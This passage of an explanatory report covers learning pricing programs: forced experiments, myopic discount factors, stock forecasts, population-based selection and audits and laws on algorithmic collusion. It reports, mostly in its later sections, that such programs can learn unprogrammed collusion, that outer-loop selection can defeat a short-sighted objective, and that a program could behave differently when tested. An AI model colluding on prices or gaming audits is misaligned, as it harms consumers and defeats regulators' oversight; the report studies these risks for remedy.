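For the shop that was stuck at 4, this rule would reduce the standard error of the slope from 3.5 to about 0.36 by day 10,000. Once the myopic price is right, the forced changes would cost less than 0.1% of revenue over the whole period, even if the program had to make one every day.

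The general conditions are that accumulated information grows at least as fast as √t and that the total squared departure from the myopic price grows no faster than √t. A policy that meets both has regret of at most order √T · log T, close to the theoretical minimum. Keskin and Zeevi also simulated rules that forced too much or too little price variation. Regret grew roughly as T^0.70 when the required information grew as t^(3/4), and roughly as T^0.80 when it grew only as log t.

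Den Boer and Zwart's version, controlled variance pricing, puts a "taboo interval" around the average past price and narrows it over time. It works for many shapes of demand curve. They tested it on 10,000 randomly generated markets for each type of demand, with these average losses for one setting of the rule:

| Type of demand | Loss after 10 periods | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
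| Normally distributed sales, straight demand curve | 5.0% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Poisson sales, exponential demand curve | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| At most one sale per period, logit demand curve | 18.4% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| At most one sale per period, slightly curved demand | 11.3% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Learning is slow when each period has at most one sale, because a single sale or refusal reveals little about demand. The test compares controlled variance pricing with another policy that experiments with prices, so it measures the loss that remains despite experimentation but not how much experimentation saves over plain myopic pricing.

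A seller of several products must vary each price enough and also vary the prices relative to one another. If it always raises and lowers them all together, it cannot separate their effects. Keskin and Zeevi therefore make the price changes point in different directions.

Experiments that shrink over time also suit only a demand curve that stays the same. Keskin and Zeevi (2015), in *Chasing Demand*, study changing demand and design policies that keep losses close to the minimum possible for a given amount of change. The bias from ignoring rivals' prices is another reason to keep experimenting.

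### Experimentation without a discount factor

Under each of these rules, the designer chooses how much the price must vary, and the program otherwise maximizes current profit. The program doesn't need to put any weight on future profit, so a seller can still avoid incomplete learning under a cap on the discount factor δ, even a cap of zero.

A program can even learn more under a fixed rule than it would with foresight. Suppose the shop's program has a δ of 0.95, which gives it an effective horizon of 20 days, and experiments only as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost. By the same approximation as before, it stops experimenting when its information total reaches about 5.6, and the remaining error costs it about 1.1% of revenue on average after that. Under the fixed rule with κ = 1, the total reaches nearly 200 by day 10,000. The error left when the foresighted program stops fits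 Rothschild's finding that even optimal experimentation can end at the wrong price.

### When changing stock does the experimenting

A seller with limited stock may not need to experiment with prices deliberately to learn about demand. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Finite Inventories*, den Boer and Zwart study a seller that starts each of many seasons with the same number of units and sells at most one per period. At each step, its program estimates demand and charges the price that would be best for the remaining stock and time if its estimates were correct. That price keeps changing as units sell and the end of the season approaches, so the seller learns about demand at different prices.

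Regret after T seasons then grows no faster than log²T. In at least one such market, it grows at least as fast as log T under any policy. The result requires at least two units of stock, because a single unit might sell in the first period and leave no variation in price. It also requires fewer units than periods, because otherwise stock is never scarce and the best price never changes. The main policy still forces a small price change late in a season if the price has hardly moved, but the paper shows that this is unnecessary if the program updates its estimates only between seasons.

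In simulations with ten periods per season, the average loss after 100 seasons was 3.6% when the seller had two units per season and 15.9% when it had eight. With eight units, the program rarely ran short, so its price varied little. Den Boer and Zwart note that stock changes don't seem to create enough price variation when both stock and demand are very large. All the best known policies for that case experiment deliberately.

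This learning without deliberate experiments depends on foresight about stock. Den Boer and Zwart call their policy myopic because it ignores the value of learning, but its prices include the opportunity cost of stock, so it does not correspond to δ = 0. In the earlier example of the hotel with one unsold room, the price falls by 0.36 over the ten days under the best policy, by 0.05 with δ = 0.35, and not at all with δ = 0. A low δ therefore also removes most of the price variation from which the seller would have learned about demand. Forced experiments can replace that variation, but the seller would still misprice scarce stock.

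### When customers remember past prices

Experiments are also no remedy when today's price changes tomorrow's demand. One reason this happens is that customers compare a price with what they are used to paying, which economists call a reference price. Suppose that the shop's average sales are now

100 − 10p + 5(r − p)

where r is yesterday's price. If the price stays the same, sales are 100 − 10p as before, and the best constant price is still 5. But a price cut attracts extra customers on the first day, because it looks like a bargain.

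If the shop has been charging 5, a myopic program cuts the price to 4.17 and earns 260 that day instead of 250. Customers then get used to the lower price. Over the next two days, the program lowers its price slightly further and earns 243 and then 241. It settles at a price of 4 and earns 240 a day. The shop could get back to earning 250 a day by charging 5 and earning only 225 on the first day, but a program with δ = 0 won't raise the price because doing so would reduce that day's profit.

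Customer loyalty has the opposite effect. Suppose that customers who leave because of a high price also stay away the next day, so average sales are

100 − 5p − 5r

In the second case, the best constant price is again 5, but half of the customers' response to a price comes a day later. A myopic program ignores that half and settles at a price of 6.67. With a discount factor of δ, the price settles at 100/(25 − 5δ) in the first case and 100/(15 + 5δ) in the second.

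| δ | Price with reference prices | Loss | Price with loyalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.0% | 6.67 | 11.1% |
| 0.35 | 4.30 | 2.0% | 5.97 | 3.8% |
| 0.50 | 4.44 | 1.2% | 5.71 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 4.94 | 0.02% | 5.06 | 0.02% |

These losses illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for a real market. In general, a myopic seller charges too little if a low price today reduces tomorrow's demand, and too much if a low price today increases it.

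Buyers who wait for a sale belong to the first group. A discount today may lead them to expect another soon, so fewer will pay the full price tomorrow. A myopic seller counts the extra sales from the discount but ignores the later sales lost because of it. Switching costs, such as the effort of moving to another bank, usually belong to the second group. A low price today wins customers who will be reluctant to leave later, so a far-sighted seller has a reason to offer new customers a better deal.

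Loyalty and switching costs can cause a policy meant to lower prices to raise them instead. In the loyalty example, reducing δ from 0.95 to 0 raises the price by almost a third, which hurts both customers and the seller.

In the table, a low but positive δ avoids much of the loss because customers remember only yesterday's price. If their reference price instead moves a tenth of the way towards the latest price each day, a program with δ = 0.35 loses 3.7%, almost as much as a fully myopic one. A δ that low gives too little weight to effects that build up over weeks.

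Better experiments would not help these programs. Once customers are used to a price of 4, the shop's sales the next day are 120 − 15p on average. Bad luck produced the same line in the first example, but here it is correct for that day. The program has learned today's demand perfectly and charges the price that maximizes today's profit. Its mistake is that its objective counts only today's profit, so more accurate estimates make it more likely to stay at 4.

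A designer could avoid this problem by holding each test price for several weeks. Average sales would then be close to 100 − 10p, and a program that maximized profit using that demand line would charge about 5. But the program would be maximizing long-run profit, even if its formal δ were zero. Rivals would also have time to respond during each test. If a rival matched every test price, the program would settle at the monopoly price, just as sellers do when their price experiments are perfectly synchronized.

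## Keeping foresight about stock and demand while removing it about rivals

A blanket cap on the discount factor δ makes a pricing program ignore both the price war that a price cut might start and the value of holding a hotel room to sell tomorrow. A designer can remove the first kind of foresight and keep the second, because stock and knowledge of demand depend mostly on the seller's own sales and experiments, while a price war depends on how rivals react.

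### A one-period objective that includes the cost of stock

In a separated design, one part of the software forecasts the opportunity cost of stock and may look as far ahead as the selling deadline. Another part chooses the price that maximizes

(price − unit cost − opportunity cost of stock) × expected sales

for the current period alone. The pricing part has a δ of 0, and the opportunity cost tells it all it needs to know about the future to ration stock.

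Revenue-management software, which airlines use to ration seats, already does the forecasting. It calculates a "bid price", which *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) describes as the marginal opportunity cost of losing capacity. Other software can then use the bid price to set prices. With correct opportunity costs, the hotel with one room and ten buyers would earn the best policy's full revenue of 0.741, compared with 0.4995 under plain myopia.

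The design has three more parts. The program experiments by a fixed rule, so it learns about demand without having to value information. It ignores the history of rivals' prices when it sets its own. It also updates synchronously, so it revalues price cuts it did not make.

| Part of the design | Route to high prices that it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-period objective with a cost of stock | Fear of punishment | Out-of-date price records, and a cost of stock that is too high |
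| Experiments by fixed rule | Getting stuck on a wrong demand estimate | Bias when rivals' experiments move in step |
| No rival price history | Punishing a rival's price cut | Reactions to rivals' current prices |
| Synchronous updating | Failure to notice that a price cut would now pay | Errors in the demand estimate used to revalue prices |

Hiding past prices conflicts with synchronous updating, which needs rivals' prices to calculate what a price cut would have earned. As with the bias from ignoring rivals, the solution is to let the program use those prices to estimate demand, but respond only to their average over a long period when it sets its own price.

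A long average also makes it harder for a rival to lead the program to higher prices. In the linear market, a far-sighted rival with a δ of 0.95 settles at a price of 0.712 when the myopic seller replies to its latest price. If the myopic seller replies to a moving average that gives the latest price a weight of 0.1%, the rival's best price falls to 0.6675, almost exactly the competitive price of 0.667, because the reward for leading comes too late to matter to it. A rival with a δ of 0.9999 values later profits enough that it would still charge about 0.71.

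When customers remember past prices, the shop's objective needs an additional term. In the reference-price example, charging 1 more today brings in five extra sales tomorrow, each worth 5. Adding a bonus of 25 per unit of price to today's profit would move the myopic shop from a price of 4 to the best price of 5. However, a bonus estimated from sales data may also include the effect of rivals' reactions. If a rival raises its price the day after the shop does, the shop's sales also rise, and the bonus then rewards the shop for starting a joint price increase. To avoid this, the estimate has to hold the rival's later price fixed.

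### When the value of stock depends on a rival

Foresight about stock has to include some foresight about rivals. In the example of the two hotels that each have one room and two days to sell it, a room left over on the second day is worth 0.25 if the rival has sold out and nothing if the rival still has its room. The competitive first-day price of 0.25 depends on each hotel understanding this.

A separated program might use the average value of the rooms it failed to sell on past first days as its forecast. If both hotels do so, the forecast settles at about 0.175, because on some first days nobody buys and both rooms are left over. The first-day price is then also 0.175, and each hotel earns 6% less than at the competitive price, compared with 33% less for fully myopic hotels.

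The hotels could recover the last 6% by forecasting the value of a room separately for each level of the rival's stock. This is foresight about a rival but not about retaliation, and it probably adds little risk of collusion. When Friedrich and colleagues hid each airline's remaining seats from its rival, the collusion index fell by only 0.02 for both PPO and DQN.

### How past high prices can carry forward

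An opportunity cost affects the price the same way a production cost does. If both sellers in the linear market subtract an opportunity cost of c, both charge (2/3)(1 + c). When stock is plentiful, c should be 0 and the price should be 2/3. If both sellers' forecasts wrongly put c at 0.5, both charge the monopoly price of 1, even though neither program predicts any punishment.

Forecasts can err in this direction because the value of a unit tomorrow depends on tomorrow's prices, including rivals' prices. Suppose a seller has a 30% chance of running out later and missing a unit it sells today. The opportunity cost of selling that unit is then 0.3 times the later price, which is 0.25 at the competitive price of 0.83. Colluding sellers would have charged about 1.18 in this market. A forecast trained on that higher price gives an opportunity cost of 0.35, so two separated programs start at 0.90.

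The excess then shrinks as new prices replace the old ones in the forecast. If each forecast uses only the latest prices, the next two prices are 0.85 and 0.84. About 20% of the excess remains after each round, or 60% if the chance of running out is 90%. Holding that chance fixed overstates the problem, since stock runs out less often at higher prices, but a forecast that averages several years of data would make the excess last longer. With identical goods, competition lowers the price only to the opportunity cost that the programs assume, so the price includes the whole error.

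A selling deadline limits the damage further. Suppose each seller has 1.2 units to sell over two days, which makes the competitive price 0.80 on both days. If both forecasts wrongly predict that the rival will charge 1 on the second day, both sellers charge 0.84 on the first. This leaves them with more stock to sell on the second day, so the price then falls to 0.76. The average price over the two days hardly changes.

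A more serious problem arises if the forecast depends on the price the program is about to charge. Suppose a seller with 20 units left could earn an extra 0.5 today by undercutting, after allowing for the opportunity cost of the units sold. The forecast values each remaining unit at 0.60 if prices stay high, but at 0.55 after a price war. A program that compares the total value of its stock would calculate a loss of about 1 from the cut and keep its price high. The stock forecast would then restore the threat of punishment, even if the program's δ for cash profit is 0.

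The one-period formula avoids this as long as the opportunity cost is the same for every price being compared. That cost then applies only to units sold today, so the calculation leaves out the effect of a price war on the other units. The forecasting part must therefore finish before the pricing part compares prices, and it must not take the seller's own latest price as an input.

No published experiment appears to have tested this design as a whole. The closest is the airline simulation by Friedrich and colleagues. But their programs maximize profit over the whole season and observe both airlines' latest prices, so a program can learn that a price cut reduces the value of its remaining seats.

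In one encouraging variation, however, Friedrich and colleagues trained PPO programs on many parallel seasons at once, and prices quickly became competitive and stayed there. They suggest that the varied experience made it hard for each program to work out its rival's strategy and adapt to it, so it learned only a best reply. The programs still planned their stock for the whole season, which suggests that foresight about stock can coexist with competitive prices, although the competitive prices here came from noisy training rather than from a separated objective.

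### When the owner keeps the most profitable version

The way a firm chooses between versions of a pricing program may undo the effect of a short-sighted objective. Managers compare versions, and automated tuning compares settings. If they keep whichever earned the most over several months, they select for long-run profit, even though no version was designed to pursue it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this possibility with a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous choice. The program does not observe that choice, but it affects the reward:

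| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. A program that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. With δ = 0, a program should defect, because only the current reward counts.

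Programs trained on their own with δ = 0 defected. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, a second process that selected among programs while they learned. It used population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the learning rate. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals between selections, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still learned with δ = 0.

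One of the two likely causes they identified is that the outer loop can reward results over a longer period than the program itself considers. To isolate this effect, they used a different outer loop that maximized total reward over the last few rounds. Cooperation appeared only when this loop counted more than one round.

The other cause is a misleading correlation, which can lead a myopic program to cooperate even without an outer loop. A program that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with δ = 0 and 10% exploration, and 10 of 30 programs kept cooperating most of the time. These programs started with one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting, and without it the programs always defected. The error resembles the omitted-rival bias, in which a seller attributes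 sales to its own high price when they were due to its rival's high price.

### How far the result carries over to pricing

In the test, a program that cooperates always receives the benefit itself, but a seller that keeps its price high benefits later only if its rivals respond. If their prices don't depend on the seller's, the version of the program that charges the most profitable price given theirs earns the most, so selection keeps the program competitive.

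When rivals do respond, the strength of selection depends on how closely they follow a price change. Suppose a manager in the linear market compares a version that charges 0.667 with one that charges 0.714, against a rival that plays a myopic best reply. The higher price earns 0.4% more. If monthly profit varies randomly by about 5%, the manager would need about 1,250 months of data on each version for the gap to reach twice its standard error. If the rival matches every price, a version that charges 1 earns 12.5% more than one that charges 0.667, and two months of data on each would be enough.

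The length of each trial also matters, because it serves as the accounting period discussed earlier. A trial that ends before the rival reacts favors the version that undercuts, while a trial of several months can favor the one that keeps prices high. The strongest effects in the tests came from large populations and frequent selection. A firm that compares five versions once a quarter is far from those conditions, though automated tuning in a simulated market comes closer.

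Economic models give different results when all sellers choose their pricing programs for profit. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) concludes that collusion is inevitable when two sellers each choose a rule that sets their price based on the rival's, and each can occasionally revise that rule. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) instead lets designers choose the settings of Q-learning programs. The only symmetric equilibrium in fixed settings has prices slightly above the competitive level, and the common practice of reducing exploration over time is not a best response.

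The range of pricing rules that owners can choose from probably explains much of the difference. Rules that react to a rival's price can reward and punish the rival, so an owner who selects for profit can find one that keeps prices high. A separated design with no rival price history offers fewer such rules. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) provides a framework that could test this, in which sellers choose a pretrained pricing policy and a rule for adapting it during play.

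Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round. The next program there receives the benefit of any cooperation, so a program that cooperates loses 0.5 and gains no advantage over the others. In most settings, cooperation fell nearly to its level without an outer loop, but it still reached 20% with ten programs and selection after every round. In the Q-learning test, swapping eliminated majority cooperation.

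A retailer could do something similar by rotating versions of its program among towns and scoring each version on that day's profit, minus the opportunity cost of stock. It would need more towns than days between reviews, so that no version returned to a town before being scored. The remedy also assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another, which would be false if a rival set one national price. It did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation, where the copies became different over time and needed different behavior. Towns with different customers could cause the same problem.

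### Reading the discount factor from the code

A regulator that required either a low δ or a separated design would need to check compliance. Harrington proposed that authorities inspect the source code or test the program with artificial inputs. A line that sets δ to 0 is easy to find but is not enough to show compliance. The inspector must also know how long a period lasts, what the profit figure includes, whether the stock forecast depends on the seller's own price, and how the owner chooses among versions.

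A neural network's source code also reveals little about its behavior, and inspections need expensive experts and could expose trade secrets (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*). A search for an explicit punishment rule would miss learned ones. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) observes that algorithms can learn simple cooperative strategies that nobody has programmed.

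### Forcing a price cut

Testers can force one program to cut its price and watch how the other responds. A sharp, temporary price war suggests punishment, but a program that isn't colluding also reacts to the cut. For example, in the linear market, a myopic seller that responds to its rival's latest price lowers its own by a quarter of the rival's cut.

Programs that keep prices high can also pass the test, because two myopic programs that have never learned that undercutting is profitable may show no retaliation.

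A better test for the separated design would hold stock, costs and the demand estimate fixed and change only the record of rivals' past prices. The program's price should then stay the same. This test would catch a direct reaction to past prices, but not an indirect one through the demand estimate or the stock forecast, so testers would have to examine those separately.

Hartline and colleagues add that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and that a program could behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. A test in a simulated market also cannot show which version the owner will keep next year.

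### Auditing regret

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the data from a program's actual use instead. The audit estimates the seller's calibrated regret, or how much it lost by not replacing one price with another. High regret means the seller was not playing a best reply. The audit suits a rule about short-sightedness, because a program that successfully maximizes current profit should have little regret. It can also detect learning failure, which a search for punishment would miss.

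The seller records its prices, its sales and the probability with which it chose each price. Suppose two sellers in the linear market mostly charge 0.8, and one of them charges 0.7 in a random 10% of periods. That seller earns 0.48 on average at 0.8 and 0.49 at 0.7, so the audit would find a regret of 0.01 per period. If random variation in sales has a standard deviation of 0.1, that gap reaches twice its standard error after roughly 2,200 periods.

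The original audit required sellers to charge every possible price with some probability. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* removes this requirement by assuming that a price the seller never tried would have earned the highest profit consistent with the data. A seller therefore cannot hide a profitable price cut by never testing it, but a competitive seller may need to experiment more to show that it is competing.

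The biggest gap in the audit is that the auditor knows only a plausible range for the seller's cost, and a seller passes if its prices fit any cost in that range. In the linear market, a price of 0.8 is a best reply for sellers with a cost of 0.2. Two sellers with no costs could therefore charge 0.8, for a profit gain of 0.64, and pass if the range includes 0.2. The refined paper found the same problem in simulations, where Q-learners that had settled on high prices showed high regret when the auditor used a narrow, accurate cost range, and low regret when the range extended far above their true cost.

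Limited stock makes this gap harder to close because the opportunity cost of stock is a real cost that the auditor cannot observe directly. It also changes over time, while Hartline and colleagues assume a fixed cost. The hotel with one room has an opportunity cost of 0.722 on the first day and zero on the last, so no single cost fits its prices, and an honest hotel could fail the audit. The auditor could subtract the opportunity cost recorded each day, but would then have to check the forecast behind it, including whether past high prices had inflated that forecast.

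An audit based on current profit can also penalize legitimate foresight about customers. The shop whose customers remember yesterday's price does best by charging 5 every day, but on any single day it could earn 260 instead of 250 by charging 4.17. The audit would count the difference as regret.

Some far-sighted sellers would pass the audit. The leader that charges 0.714 against a myopic rival gives up only about 0.4% of its current profit, which an audit with a reasonable margin for error would probably miss. The refined paper also stresses that the audit tests one run of a program, not the program itself, so a pass in one market doesn't guarantee a pass in another.

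### Time horizons in current rules

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. It does not mention an algorithm's discount factor, time horizon or objective, so a myopic algorithm is not exempt.

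California's law on common pricing algorithms doesn't affect businesses that use their own proprietary pricing tools, according to a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. It therefore doesn't cover two sellers whose separate far-sighted programs learn to collude. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) recounts that an early draft aimed to ban algorithms that rely on nonpublic competitor data. Legislators dropped that provision, which would have restricted the data a program could use but not how far ahead it could plan.

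British guidance addresses the problem more directly. The Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) warns that advanced systems told to maximize profit may learn to coordinate without any human intent to collude. It advises businesses not to share sensitive information with competitors, to take care when using the same algorithm as a rival, and to audit data and algorithms where needed. It suggests explicit anti-collusion constraints for tools based on language models but gives no advice about time horizons.

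The Competition and Markets Authority also says it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without proving that the sellers reached any understanding. That power could conceivably support a limit on a program's objective, although the guidance does not propose one.

Van Bael & Bellis' *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) reports that the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover pricing algorithms in their chapter on information exchange. According to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), the guidelines treat conduct as likely to resemble a cartel when competitors agree to use a common pricing algorithm or coordinate through a shared third party. Both situations involve links between sellers, and neither depends on how much weight a program gives to future profit.

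US courts have been reluctant to punish coordination without an agreement, partly because they could not see what to order instead. Hartline and colleagues quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A court could give such an order more easily for a pricing program than for a manager, by specifying the program's objective and inputs. The order would also have to cover the stock forecast and how the owner selects new versions, since either could bring rivals' reactions back into the price.
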